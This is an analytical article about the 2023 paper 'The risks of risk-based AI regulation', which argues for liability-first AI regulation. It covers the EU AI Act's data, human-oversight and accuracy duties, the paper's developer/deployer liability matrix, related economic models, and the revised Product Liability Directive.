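# "The risks of risk-based AI regulation: taking liability seriously" by Kretschmer, Kretschmer, Peukert and Peukert

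## The paper, its authors and the law it addressed

In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023), Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues argue that legal liability should be the main tool for regulating artificial intelligence. They wrote while the European Union was finishing its AI Act, which instead requires firms to meet certain duties before they may sell or use an AI system. The duties are stricter for systems that legislators expect to be more dangerous. The authors doubt that legislators can foresee what a technology with so many uses will do. They would mostly let firms go ahead, hold them liable when a system breaks the law, and rely on the threat of liability to make them careful.

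They also want regulation to start with what goes into an AI system, above all the data. If a breach of law occurs, they think the firm should know what its inputs were and how to retrain the system to remedy the breach. Product safety law, from which the EU borrowed its method, instead starts with a harm and works backward to measures that make it less likely.

In the paper, "liability" means more than paying damages. *Europe and the Global Race to Regulate AI* (2023), a short version of the argument on the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog, describes rules that settle who must act, who must put things right and, last, who must "possibly pay". For example, a firm whose hiring software turned out to discriminate would first have to fix the software.

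The paper combines a focus on inputs with liability after the event, and the two are in some tension. Christian Peukert, one of the four authors, says in the University of Lausanne's *Data inputs must be the focus of AI and its regulation* that inputs are easier to understand and control before deployment than outputs are to predict. That could just as well be an argument for checking data in advance. The authors differ from the EU's drafters on who sets the standard. The draft Act set requirements for good data that the authors thought unworkable. Under their proposal, the firm decides how much to spend on its data, knowing that it will be liable for the result.

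### Four authors and several versions

Martin Kretschmer of the University of Glasgow and Alexander Peukert of Goethe University Frankfurt are lawyers. Tobias Kretschmer of LMU Munich and Christian Peukert of HEC Lausanne, the University of Lausanne's business school, work in management and economics. They explain in a note that they are "four unrelated academics" who work in the same field from different disciplines, and that people inevitably mix them up. They ask readers to cite them in random order.

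Christian Peukert and Tobias Kretschmer had already written papers together on European privacy law and online music videos, according to IDEAS's *Christian Peukert* page. Alexander Peukert later co-chaired the group that drafted the copyright rules in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2024 and 2025, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *Prof. Dr. Alexander Peukert*. Christian Peukert later wrote *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025) at the request of the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. Both jobs concerned copyright, so they don't indicate that the liability proposal had persuaded anyone.

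The University of Lausanne cites a version of the paper dated 27 September 2023. The Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a network of economists, issued the paper as a discussion paper on 10 October, and the authors posted a free copy on the preprint server arXiv on 3 November. The Verfassungsblog essay followed on 10 November. The authors also wrote a column for CEPR, "The global AI regulation race".

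The paper does not seem to have been published in a journal. Its entries in IDEAS and EconPapers, two catalogues of economics research, list no journal version; EconPapers last updated its entry in August 2025. One circulating copy is dated 12 August 2024, after the AI Act came into force, but its abstract still describes the Act as being in final negotiations. The paper's argument is best read as a response to the draft of autumn 2023.

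### The precedent of internet law

Lawyers call a duty *ex ante* if a firm must meet it before selling or using a product. Liability is *ex post* if it arises only after harm or a breach of law. A restaurant's duty to pass a kitchen inspection before opening is ex ante, while its liability to a customer who gets food poisoning from its food is ex post.

Kretschmer and colleagues call the AI Act a radical departure from how governments had previously treated information technology. They compare it with the law of the early commercial internet, when legislators in the US and Europe let online services start up without prior approval and dealt with unlawful content afterwards. Under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act (1996), a website does not count as the publisher of what its users post. Section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) created "notice and takedown",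 under which a hosting service is not liable for its users' copyright infringements if it promptly removes the material once the copyright owner complains and meets certain other conditions. The EU's e-Commerce Directive (2000) applied a similar rule to illegal content in general. A host is not liable for material it does not know about, but it must act quickly once it knows, and member states may not oblige it to monitor everything it stores.

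These laws support the claim that governments once let a new technology spread without vetting it first, but they are weaker evidence that liability keeps a technology safe. Section 230 mostly protects sites from liability, and US courts have applied it even where a site knew about the offending post and left it up. Notice and takedown and the European rule come closer to what the authors have in mind, because under both a firm that learns of a breach and does nothing loses its protection. But all three laws deal with intermediaries carrying other people's content. An AI developer builds the system that causes the harm, so it looks more like an ordinary manufacturer.

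The EU had also begun to move away from the older model before it regulated AI. Its Digital Services Act of 2022 kept the conditional exemption for platforms but added due diligence duties that apply before any particular breach. "Radical departure" is therefore a fair description of the change from the law of 2000, but rather less so of the change from the law of 2022.

### The draft AI Act in autumn 2023

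By that autumn the Commission, the Parliament and the Council of member state governments were in "trilogue", closed negotiations to merge their versions of the bill. All three accepted the Commission's basic scheme of sorting AI by risk.

At the top stood practices that the Act would prohibit outright. The Verfassungsblog essay lists four:

- subliminal techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour
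- systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a group defined by age or disability
- unjustified or disproportionate social scoring by public authorities
- "real-time" remote biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement, except where strictly necessary

High-risk systems ranked below these, and firms could sell them only under detailed conditions. A system counted as high-risk if it was a product that EU safety law already covered, such as a machine, a medical device or a toy, or a safety component of one. It also counted if its maker intended it for a sensitive area, such as education, employment, critical infrastructure, access to essential services or law enforcement. The developer, whom the Act calls the "provider", had to manage risks throughout the system's life, put it through a conformity assessment (a check that it meets the legal requirements) and register it in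 an EU database before it went on the market. The draft also set standards for training data and human oversight, the two duties that the authors criticized in most detail.

The draft imposed few requirements on most other systems. Some were subject to transparency rules, so that chatbot users, for example, would know they were talking to a machine. Codes of conduct for the rest were voluntary.

Large language models fitted this scheme badly because it sorts systems largely by their purpose. The drafters therefore added two more categories. *General-purpose AI* meant a system that its provider intended for generally applicable functions, such as recognising speech or answering questions, and that others might build into many further systems. Any such system that "may" serve as high-risk AI, or as a component of it, had to meet the high-risk requirements. This condition is very broad, since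 somebody can always use a general chatbot to sort job applications. The Council's text exempted providers from this rule if they expressly excluded every high-risk use.

The Parliament added a category for *foundation models*, which are trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many tasks. Their developers would have to identify and reduce "reasonably foreseeable risks", supply documentation to firms building on the model, and publish a detailed summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Kretschmer et al. attribute both this category and that of general-purpose systems to the "ChatGPT frenzy". That is right for the foundation-model rules, but the Council had been drafting provisions on general-purpose systems since late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared.

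Anyone placing an AI system on the European market would have to comply with the Act, wherever they had built the system, and the authors feared that unrealistic advance duties would push investment toward more lenient countries. The Council and the Parliament reached a deal on the night of 8 December 2023, as World Finance's *The global race for AI regulation* recounts, only four weeks after the Verfassungsblog essay. The adopted Act kept the risk hierarchy, which Ebers, in *Truly risk based regulation of artificial intelligence*, describes as having four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

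### The two liability proposals of 2022

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission proposed two liability directives meant to work alongside the AI Act, one for each of the main types of claim.

Under *strict liability*, an injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not show that the manufacturer did anything wrong. Under *fault-based liability*, the injured person must also prove a wrongful act or omission. Suppose a robot mower injures a child because it fails to recognise the child's foot. A strict liability claim would depend on whether the mower was as safe as it should have been, however diligently the manufacturer tested the vision system. In a fault-based claim, the family would have to find out who made which mistake.

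The European Commission's 2022 proposal on *liability for defective products* dealt with strict liability and would replace the Product Liability Directive of 1985, whose definitions predate modern software. It confirmed that AI systems are "products" and extended liability to software makers and to digital services that a product depends on, such as a self-driving car's navigation. Manufacturers would be liable for changes after the sale, including those from updates or machine learning. The proposal also made defects easier to prove in complex cases. It covered only material losses from death, injury, property damage or data loss, so a job applicant unfairly rejected by an algorithm could not claim compensation under it.

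That applicant would need a claim under national law, usually one based on fault. The European Commission's 2022 proposal on *adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence*, or AI Liability Directive, dealt with such claims. It covered any type of damage and any type of victim. The Commission worried that because AI is complex and opaque, victims might find it difficult or prohibitively expensive to identify the liable person and prove their case. Article 1, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, confines the directive to the burden of proof and the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Under set conditions, courts would presume certain facts in the victim's favour, and the defendant could rebut the presumption. The Commission chose not to reverse the burden of proof, for fear of discouraging innovation, and left strict liability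 to a later review. The EU adopted the product liability reform in 2024, but the Commission has since withdrawn the AI Liability Directive.

The Commission saw safety rules and liability as "two sides of the same coin". Safety rules lower the risk of harm, liability compensates people who are harmed anyway, and the threat of having to pay gives firms a reason to follow the rules. Hacker (2022), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, which the paper cites, also treats the liability proposals and the AI Act as inherently intertwined, although he calls the EU's approach half-hearted. Kretschmer and colleagues object that the liability directives were "an afterthought", when liability should have been the central means of making AI safe.

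Putting liability first would take more than a change of emphasis, because the Commission's fault-based proposal relied on the AI Act. A developer's failure to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems was an important trigger for easing the victim's burden of proof. Without those requirements, a claimant would have less basis for arguing that a developer was careless. It is also unclear what worries firms about liability. In a 2020 survey that the Commission quotes, 43% of companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, more than named any other. Clear liability law would help if these companies were unsure of the rules, but a system built around liability might deter them further if they simply did not want to be liable.

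In the Verfassungsblog essay, the authors write that societies are right to regulate the development of unacceptably dangerous technologies, such as nuclear power, in advance. They argue that AI is more like electricity, a general-purpose technology whose uses nobody can list beforehand. The comparison is slightly awkward because EU law has required electrical equipment to meet safety standards before sale since the 1970s, though those rules apply to the appliance and not to the current. By that analogy, advance duties make more sense for a medical device or a hiring tool than for the foundation model underneath it.

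## Why the authors thought the draft Act's data and oversight duties would fail

Kretschmer and colleagues thought the draft Act required things that firms could not deliver, even for hiring tools and medical devices, where duties in advance make the most sense. They mainly criticized Article 10(3) of the Commission's 2021 proposal. It required "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete" data for training a high-risk system, tuning it (validation) and measuring how well it handles cases it has not seen (testing). They argued that these criteria were unrealistic and clashed with basic statistical concepts in machine learning. They also criticized Article 14, on human oversight, and Article 15, on accuracy.

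### The four criteria for data

The authors point out that a dataset could count as "complete" in three ways. A lender's data, for instance, might hold one fact about every adult in the country, every fact about a single adult, or every fact about every adult. They call the last the *ground truth*. Engineers more often use the term for the correct answer they check a prediction against, such as whether a borrower repaid. A lender lacks the ground truth in both senses, because it doesn't know everything about everyone and never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

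According to the authors, checking whether data are "representative" or "free of errors" requires knowing the ground truth. A representative dataset has the same average, spread and skew as the whole population, so checking it requires knowledge of that population. Nobody can certify that records contain no errors without correct values to compare them with. The authors consider the requirement that data be "relevant" redundant, since a system trained on data with no correlation to the desired output would not work.

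This argument is convincing for "complete" and "free of errors", taken literally, but less convincing for "representative" and "relevant". Statisticians routinely check a sample's ages and regions against a census without having a complete dataset. Data can also predict well and still be wrong for the job. For example, a model trained on adult chest X-rays may be accurate for adults but a poor choice for a children's hospital. Developers can also find many errors without the ground truth, by looking for duplicate records, impossible birth dates or scans that two doctors have labelled differently.

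The authors also object that some errors matter far more than others. Some errors bias a model's results. For example, if a firm collects usage data only at certain times of day, it misses everyone who is offline then, and a credit-scoring model built on that data may systematically score those people inaccurately. Collecting more data at the same hours won't help. Other errors only make results less precise. Random lens flare in photographs is unrelated to what the photographs show, so its effects tend to average out. A self-driving car still can't tolerate much flare, because a single misread image may cause a crash, but a system that only recommends actions to a person can tolerate more.

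The two kinds can overlap. Random mistakes in recorded income, for example, make a model underestimate how much income matters. If the records contain more of these mistakes for self-employed people, the model will work less well for them than for others.

Which errors are acceptable also depends on the application. A content moderation system may leave an illegal post up or take a lawful one down. The authors think leaving the illegal post up is the mistake to avoid, though a free-speech lawyer might well disagree. In their Verfassungsblog essay, they add that counting either kind of error requires at least a rough idea of the ground truth, which is nearly impossible to get where freedom of speech is at stake.

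### Why good data does not stay good

Some developers could never assemble a dataset that met the four criteria. The authors describe the *cold start* problem, in which no relevant data exists yet and the developer must use a correlated substitute. For example, a lender entering a new country might start with repayment records from a neighbouring one. Other data exists but is unavailable because publishers keep it behind paywalls, people keep it private, or data protection and copyright law forbid its use. Even a language model with access to all the text on the internet can learn only what people chose to make public.

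A developer who did succeed would not stay compliant for long, because data goes stale as the world changes. New topics arise, and science corrects old misconceptions. The authors call this *concept drift*. Sometimes only the inputs change. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a new X-ray machine, whose images may look different from those a model learned from. A model's own outputs can also alter the data it later receives. For example, a bank that lends only to applicants its model approves will collect repayment records only for those applicants.

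People also change data on purpose. The authors expect businesses to practise "AI optimization", tailoring what they publish so that AI systems favour them, much as they already do for search engines. Attackers may feed a system misleading examples, and companies may one day pay to influence a model's answers. The authors call the resulting damage to data *contamination*.

Retraining on fresh data can help with drift and contamination, but it costs money, and a firm will compare that cost with its own benefit. Suppose that retraining a credit model costs €2 million, saves the lender €1 million in bad loans and spares wrongly rejected applicants €3 million in losses. Retraining would leave society €2 million better off, but the lender would lose €1 million, so it keeps the old model. The authors complain that Article 15, which required consistent accuracy throughout a system's life, did not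 reflect such trade-offs.

But a gap between private and social benefit is a standard reason to regulate. A duty to retrain could close the gap, and so could liability if the rejected applicants can claim their losses. The strict liability rules that the Commission proposed in 2022 didn't cover such losses.

### The case against human oversight

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Kretschmer and colleagues call this "highly problematic" because many systems produce too many outputs for anyone to check them all. Reviewers would have to rely on samples, which tend to miss rare failures.

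Suppose that one output in 100,000 is harmful, and that a reviewer who never makes a mistake checks 10,000 outputs at random. The reviewer has only about a 9.5% chance of finding a harmful one (1 − 0.99999^10,000). A 95% chance would take about 300,000 checks. At a minute each, that is 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Meanwhile, a service that produces ten million outputs a day would produce about a hundred harmful ones daily.

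Firms can improve these odds by using software to flag suspicious outputs for review. More importantly, many high-risk systems don't work at this scale. A recruiter using software to rank applicants can look at each case, and so can a doctor using it to read scans. The sampling objection applies much better to content moderation, which the Commission's list of high-risk uses did not include.

The authors next object that people react slowly, so a reviewer who spots a harmful output may be too late to stop it. Oversight then helps only if the fault is systematic, because noticing the pattern can prevent further harm. The authors also warn that oversight work can cause lasting distress, particularly in content moderation.

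Finally, they doubt that people can judge whether an algorithm works as intended, and note that many AI systems are more accurate than most people. Experts might do better, but their time is expensive and they would probably find the work dull. The evidence cited for this is rather indirect. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), by Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, is about people's ability to recognise AI-written text, which is a different skill from spotting a wrong credit score. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2023), by Katz and colleagues, is about the model's ability, not its overseers'. A person who scores lower than a model may still catch some of its mistakes if the two tend to make different ones.

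The Act requires overseers to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. According to a later paper, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), traditional compliance tests cannot easily address a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can press a stop button to see if it works, but it is much harder to find out whether a clerk who has just accepted 500 correct recommendations is still reading the next one. The problem extends beyond Europe, since Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific requirements. This doesn't prove that oversight fails, but it does mean that a firm might comply on paper while its overseers catch few errors.

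People who have to apply the Act don't seem to want oversight dropped. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, interviewed companies and civil society groups for the Bertelsmann Foundation, with support from the German AI Association. They propose moving many AI products from the Act's direct reach to their own sectors' safety rules. Their interviews and a workshop suggested that those rules would need updating mainly on human oversight.

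### What the EU adopted

The EU softened the data criteria. Under the final Article 10(3), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, data must still be relevant but need only be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", error-free and complete. All four criteria are relative to the system's intended purpose.

Most of this softening predates the paper. By the time Kretschmer and colleagues called the criteria unrealistic, two of the three negotiating institutions had already moved away from the literal version. The Council of the EU's position, announced on 6 December 2022 in *General Approach on AI Act*, required error-free and complete data only "to the best extent possible". The Parliament's 2023 text asked for data that was "sufficiently representative, appropriately vetted for errors" and as complete as possible, as quoted by the law firm Baker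 Botts in *Preparing for the EU AI Act*. The final version looks like a blend of the two. Kretschmer and colleagues list both institutions' texts in their notes but quote only the Commission's.

Their point about cost holds up better, because Article 10 does not specify how representative is "sufficiently" representative, or whether "possible" means technically feasible or affordable. A summary on the European Commission's website still describes the datasets as "relevant, representative, and free of errors". The summary isn't legally binding, but a small firm that read only that would think the rule was roughly the one in the 2021 draft.

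Other parts of Article 10 require developers to assess whether suitable data is available, identify gaps and take account of the setting in which people will use the system. The 2021 draft contained similar duties, so the authors exaggerate when they write that the Act ignored the realities of input data.

Hacker and colleagues instead argue that developers can sometimes correct bias more reliably by adjusting a model or its outputs than by rebalancing its training data. They want Article 10 to let a firm defend itself by showing that it fixed an imbalance at a later stage. This is also awkward for Kretschmer and colleagues, who want regulation to concentrate on inputs, because a regulator who looked only at the data could condemn a system whose results were fair.

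Article 15 kept the requirement of "appropriate" and consistent accuracy almost word for word. The adopted text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, also requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce harmful feedback loops "as far as possible". Where appropriate, they must guard against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. The law therefore covers changing and manipulated data, but again doesn't specify how much a firm must spend.

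Hacker and colleagues point out that "accuracy" can mislead when failures are rare. If one patient in a hundred is ill, a system that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate but detects none of the ill patients. By the same measure, the system in the sampling example is 99.999% accurate. For diagnosis, they recommend sensitivity, the share of ill patients a system detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. The article partly allows for this, because it also mentions "other relevant performance metrics".

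The final Article 14 gives the authors less of what they wanted. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand a system's relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe stop. The measures must suit the system's risks and autonomy, so the article does not seem to require people to check everything. Developers may also build safeguards into the system, and an automatic safeguard can act faster than a person. But the article does not address reviewers' distress, and its remedy for automation bias is to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it.

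For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If EU or national lawmakers consider this double check disproportionate, they can waive it in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the fields where a wrong match can do the most damage.

### The 2026 amendments and the duty to summarise training content

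No developer has yet had to comply with Articles 10, 14 and 15. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and a year later to AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), known as the AI Omnibus, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 but did not change the wording of Articles 10(3), 14 and 15.

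The legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and on member states being slow to set up authorities, and they conceded that the burden of compliance was "heavier than expected". This only partly supports the authors, because the legislators did not find the duties impossible to meet. Still, the missing standards are supposed to set out how firms can comply in practice, and without them "sufficiently representative" remains vague.

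One amendment eases the problem of legally unusable data. To find out whether a system discriminates by ethnicity or health, a developer may need to process the personal data that EU law protects most strictly. The original Act permitted this for high-risk systems, but Hacker and colleagues warned that the permission would begin only when the duties did, too late for developers who wanted to prepare. The new Article 4a already applies, and it extends the permission to deployers and to other AI systems and models. A firm may use the sensitive data only if it shows that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

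Two other changes weaken the regime where the authors saw problems. Firms once had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level, which does little to address doubts about overseers' judgement. The European Parliament and Council of the EU also clarified an exemption for older systems. If a firm lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Among other systems, the exemption covers those that nobody updates, which are the most exposed to concept drift.

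Since August 2025, a separate duty in Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, although they have until August 2027 to do so for models already on the market when the duty took effect. The summary must cover all training content, not only copyrighted material as in the Parliament's draft. The Omnibus did not amend this duty.

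The summary of sources is the closest the Act comes to Kretschmer and colleagues' demand that firms know their inputs. But it mainly helps publishers check whether a developer used their websites, and it reveals little about errors, gaps or drift. Kretschmer and colleagues would go further, letting developers escape liability only if they had sufficiently disclosed their inputs.

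## How the paper would divide liability between developers and deployers

Kretschmer and colleagues divide liability between the developer, who builds an AI system, and the deployer, who uses it or offers it to others. The division depends partly on what caused a data problem. A problem is *exogenous* if no participant caused it strategically, as when the right data doesn't exist yet or the world has changed since training. It is *endogenous* if it results from participants' behaviour, such as attempts to game the system.

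The division also depends on how often the system needs updating. In *one-shot deployment*, the developer trains the system once and rarely has to update it. The Verfassungsblog essay gives the example of parking garage software that reads number plates, which hardly change in appearance. In *continuous deployment*, the system needs regular updates, often with data from its users. A chatbot built on a large language model works this way.

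Together, these distinctions produce the paper's liability matrix:

| | One-shot deployment | Continuous deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Exogenous data issue** | Developer | Developer |
| **Endogenous data issue** | Deployer | Developer and deployer jointly |

### Four cases

If a government introduces a new number-plate layout and the garage's software can't read it, the developer is liable. Nobody has manipulated anything, and the developer knows how to retrain the software and can spread the cost over all the garages that use it. The garage operator probably doesn't have the training images.

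If a driver instead gets in with a fake plate, the garage operator is liable as the deployer. It can post an attendant at the entrance or check whether the car's make and colour match its records. A developer who sold the software years ago can do little about a particular driver.

In the first chatbot case, the chatbot serves speakers of one language badly because that language is underrepresented in the training data. The developer is liable for this too, although the system is in continuous deployment. A bank that uses the chatbot for customer service did not choose the training data and usually can't add to it, though it could decide not to offer the service in that language.

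The paper would hold the developer and deployer jointly liable if someone injects biased data into a bank's chatbot, for example by flooding it with slanted feedback that the developer then uses for training. The bank, as deployer, sees its customers' conversations and may notice the campaign, while the developer decides which feedback to train the model on.

According to the University of Lausanne, Christian Peukert and his co-authors want this allocation to encourage everyone involved to work for better data. In these examples it does so fairly well, because liability falls on a party that could have done something about the problem. The allocation fits less well with the warning in the Verfassungsblog essay that too heavy a burden on developers would favour large firms, which can shoulder the legal risk, and would push development toward applications with little liability. The matrix makes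 developers liable, alone or jointly, in three of its four cells.

### The rules that go with the matrix

Developers and deployers would also have a joint duty to correct unlawful outcomes quickly. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells users that a local politician has a criminal conviction. The deployer can block answers about her the same day, but only the developer can retrain the model. If only one of them had this duty, either the quick fix or the lasting one might not be made.

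A developer could not pass this duty downstream by contract. The Verfassungsblog essay objects to developers routinely using terms such as "we will not be liable to you under any theory of liability". A start-up that builds on a large company's model has little power to negotiate such a clause away. Without a ban on these clauses, the matrix would apply only where no contract overrode it.

Requiring firms to know their inputs and how to retrain a system is partly an *ex ante* rule. A firm can't reconstruct a record of its training data after a complaint arrives, so it has to start keeping one before anything goes wrong.

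Developers would have to disclose their inputs to escape liability, so a developer that kept its data secret could not escape liability just because the matrix assigns it to the deployer.

The paper proposes a separate rule for open-source models, which anyone may download and change. A deployer who adapts such a model would be primarily liable for the result. The original developer often earns nothing from the model and doesn't know who is using it, so it couldn't price the risk or supervise the use. Kretschmer et al. hope liability rules will leave room for open-source innovation, in which they think European firms are particularly strong.

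### Gaps in the matrix: an analysis

The fake plate is a convenient example because the manipulation happens at the garage's own entrance. Suppose instead that an attacker slips doctored pictures into a public image collection, and that software trained on it opens the barrier for any plate with a certain sticker. The problem is endogenous and the deployment is one-shot, so the matrix makes the garage operator liable. But the operator bought a finished product and could not have screened the pictures, while the developer could at least have tried. The disclosure rule helps if the developer kept its sources secret, but not if it published them, since no garage operator is going to find a few doctored pictures among millions. It would make more sense to base liability on who controlled the data when it was manipulated.

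The line between exogenous and endogenous problems is also hard to draw. The Verfassungsblog essay treats data that is unavailable because of privacy concerns as an exogenous issue, but people's decisions about what to make public as strategic behaviour. If a chatbot gave poor advice about a rare disease because privacy law kept patient records out of its training data, the developer alone would be liable. If the data was missing because the few specialists chose not to publish what they knew, the problem seems to be endogenous, and the deployer would be liable as well. A patient who followed the advice would have to find out why the data was missing before knowing whom to sue.

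A developer can also influence which column of the matrix applies by choosing whether to keep updating its system. It shares liability for endogenous problems if it does, but has none if it sells the system as a finished product. A developer worried about manipulation therefore has a reason to stop updating, even though updates are often the best defence.

The paper leaves open whether liability should be strict or fault-based, how a claimant would prove causation and how joint defendants would share the cost. The choice between strict and fault-based liability matters even in the simplest case. Under fault-based liability, the developer of the garage software would pay for the failure with the new plates only if it was careless, for example by ignoring an official announcement of the new layout.

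Hacker would reserve truly strict liability for high-risk systems that should not harm anyone, such as self-driving cars and medical AI. Credit scoring is different because it is supposed to turn some people down, and a developer should not have to pay every rejected applicant. For such systems, he proposes that courts presume a defect and causation but let the defendant rebut both presumptions. The matrix could accommodate this distinction because it specifies who is liable but not under what conditions.

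Causation would be hardest to prove in the joint cell. A chatbot's biased answer may result from injected feedback, a gap in the original data or both, but the claimant can see only the answer. If both firms are liable, it also matters whether the claimant can collect the full sum from either. Without that right, someone harmed by a small deployer's chatbot might recover only part of the loss if the deployer goes bankrupt.

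### Two economic models

Economists have since used formal models to study whether developers or deployers should be liable. The two models below show when it is useful to make the deployer liable, though neither distinguishes data problems by origin, and the papers presenting them don't cite Kretschmer and colleagues.

In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) consider an expert, such as a doctor, who must choose between a safe option and a risky one that may harm a third party. She can buy advice from an AI system. The advice is correct when the system is reliable but random when it hallucinates, so a system that is reliable with probability *p* gives the right advice with probability (1 + *p*)/2. The expert can pay to check the advice, which reveals some but not all hallucinations. The developer can pay to make the system more accurate, but the expert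 can't observe this investment.

If the expert (the "operator") is liable, she checks and acts as society would want, given the system's accuracy. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because it pays no damages and can't charge more for an improvement that the buyer can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the expert may check too little because the developer will pay for her mistakes. If she cares strongly about her reputation, she may instead check too much or take too few risks.

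De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability can produce higher combined profits only if it gets the operator to check. In their model, these profits also measure social welfare if damages fully compensate victims. Once the underlying technology is accurate enough, developer liability is always better.

In the paper's numerical example, the risky option is worth 4 to the expert and has a 30% chance of causing harm of 20, plus a loss of 4 to her own reputation. Checking costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. The paper's formulas then imply that a liable expert checks favourable advice when the system's reliability is between about 14% and 89%. Below that range she doesn't follow the advice, and above it she follows it without checking. If the developer is liable, she never checks. Even so, operator liability is better only up to a reliability of about 65%. At that point a liable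 developer would raise reliability to about 76%, and that improvement is worth as much as the lost checking.

This supports making the garage operator liable in the fake-plate cell, provided that an attendant can catch fakes cheaply and the software is not yet very good. It also suggests that the assignment of liability in each cell should be open to change. The case for making the operator liable weakens as the software improves, but the matrix would assign liability the same way in 2023 and 2033. In the doctored-picture case, the operator's checks would achieve much less, so the model gives little reason to make the operator liable.

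If buyers can observe accuracy, however, operator liability produces both the right investment and the right amount of checking, because customers will pay more for a better system. This is an economic argument for letting developers escape liability through disclosure, although a description of the training data is a poor substitute for a measured error rate.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the operator has checked the output. This rule further weakens the case for operator liability, but it leads to excessive checking and requires courts to verify whether the operator checked. If the two parties share liability, a larger share for the operator improves her decisions but reduces the developer's investment. The best split depends on which effect matters more, so the word "jointly" in the matrix leaves much of the division of liability undecided.

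*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) is mainly about shared liability. In its model, the manufacturer again chooses how accurate to make an AI system, and the user decides how much effort to put into her own judgement. Full user liability is ideal if the user estimates the system's accuracy correctly. She will then pay more for a more accurate system because it lowers her expected damages, which gives the manufacturer the right incentive. This agrees with De Chiara and colleagues' finding for observable accuracy.

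But users may trust a system too much. A user who believes that a 98% accurate system is 99% accurate expects half as many errors as will occur, so she puts in too little effort. The manufacturer invests too much if users overestimate the benefit of each improvement and therefore overpay for accuracy, and too little if they are already so confident that they hardly notice improvements.

Obidzinski and Oytana show that making the manufacturer bear part of the liability can help, but only under certain conditions. Bearing less of the liability directly weakens the user's incentive to be careful. But if the manufacturer was investing too much in accuracy, sharing liability leads it to choose a lower level, which encourages the user to rely more on her own judgement. Her effort increases only if this second effect outweighs the first. If the manufacturer was investing too little, sharing liability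 may raise accuracy or lower it further.

The argument for sharing liability therefore depends on how people use a system, and overconfident users may be just as common with one-shot systems. A doctor, for example, can trust a scan-reading program too much whether or not its developer updates it. Obidzinski and Oytana concede that the best split varies with the algorithm and the context, and that a policymaker would rarely have the information needed to determine it.

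### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU has meanwhile made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software, through *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), as the Commission had proposed. According to the preamble to the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the final text before publication, this covers AI systems that customers use through the cloud. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

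The directive still covers a narrower range of harms than the paper does. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, but excludes property used exclusively for work and data used even partly for work. Since the 2022 proposal, legislators have added non-material losses such as pain and suffering, where national law compensates them. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim by themselves. Most versions of the paper's four examples would therefore fall outside the directive. For example, it gives no claim to a driver turned away by the garage or a customer who gets worse service in her own language.

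Suppose, however, that the garage's barrier comes down on a private car because the software can't read the new number plates. Under the directive, the manufacturer is liable if the system is defective, and so is the maker of a defective software component that the manufacturer built into it. The developer would also be liable under the matrix. If the barrier instead comes down because another driver's fake plate causes a software error, the garage operator is liable under the matrix. Under the directive, the manufacturer of a defective system remains fully liable even if a third party contributed to the damage. The same rule makes the manufacturer liable for harm from doctored training pictures if they made the system unsafe.

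Under the directive, a deployer counts as a manufacturer if it presents the product as its own by putting its name on it, or if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Merely using a system does not make a deployer liable under the directive, but victims may still sue such deployers under national law, usually by proving fault.

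Under the directive, manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product, but not if the defect comes from software within their control, including updates, machine learning or the lack of an update needed for safety. Being able to supply updates counts as control, so a developer can't escape liability by selling a system as finished and then neglecting it. The preamble makes an exception where the owner fails to install a safety update that the manufacturer has supplied.

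The directive's rule for open-source software is close to the paper's. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. The exemption does not cover software supplied in exchange for money, or for personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that fine-tunes a model may count as the manufacturer if the change is substantial. It can defend itself by proving that the defect lies in a part it didn't modify, though this may be hard to prove for a neural network because fine-tuning can change its behaviour in unexpected places.

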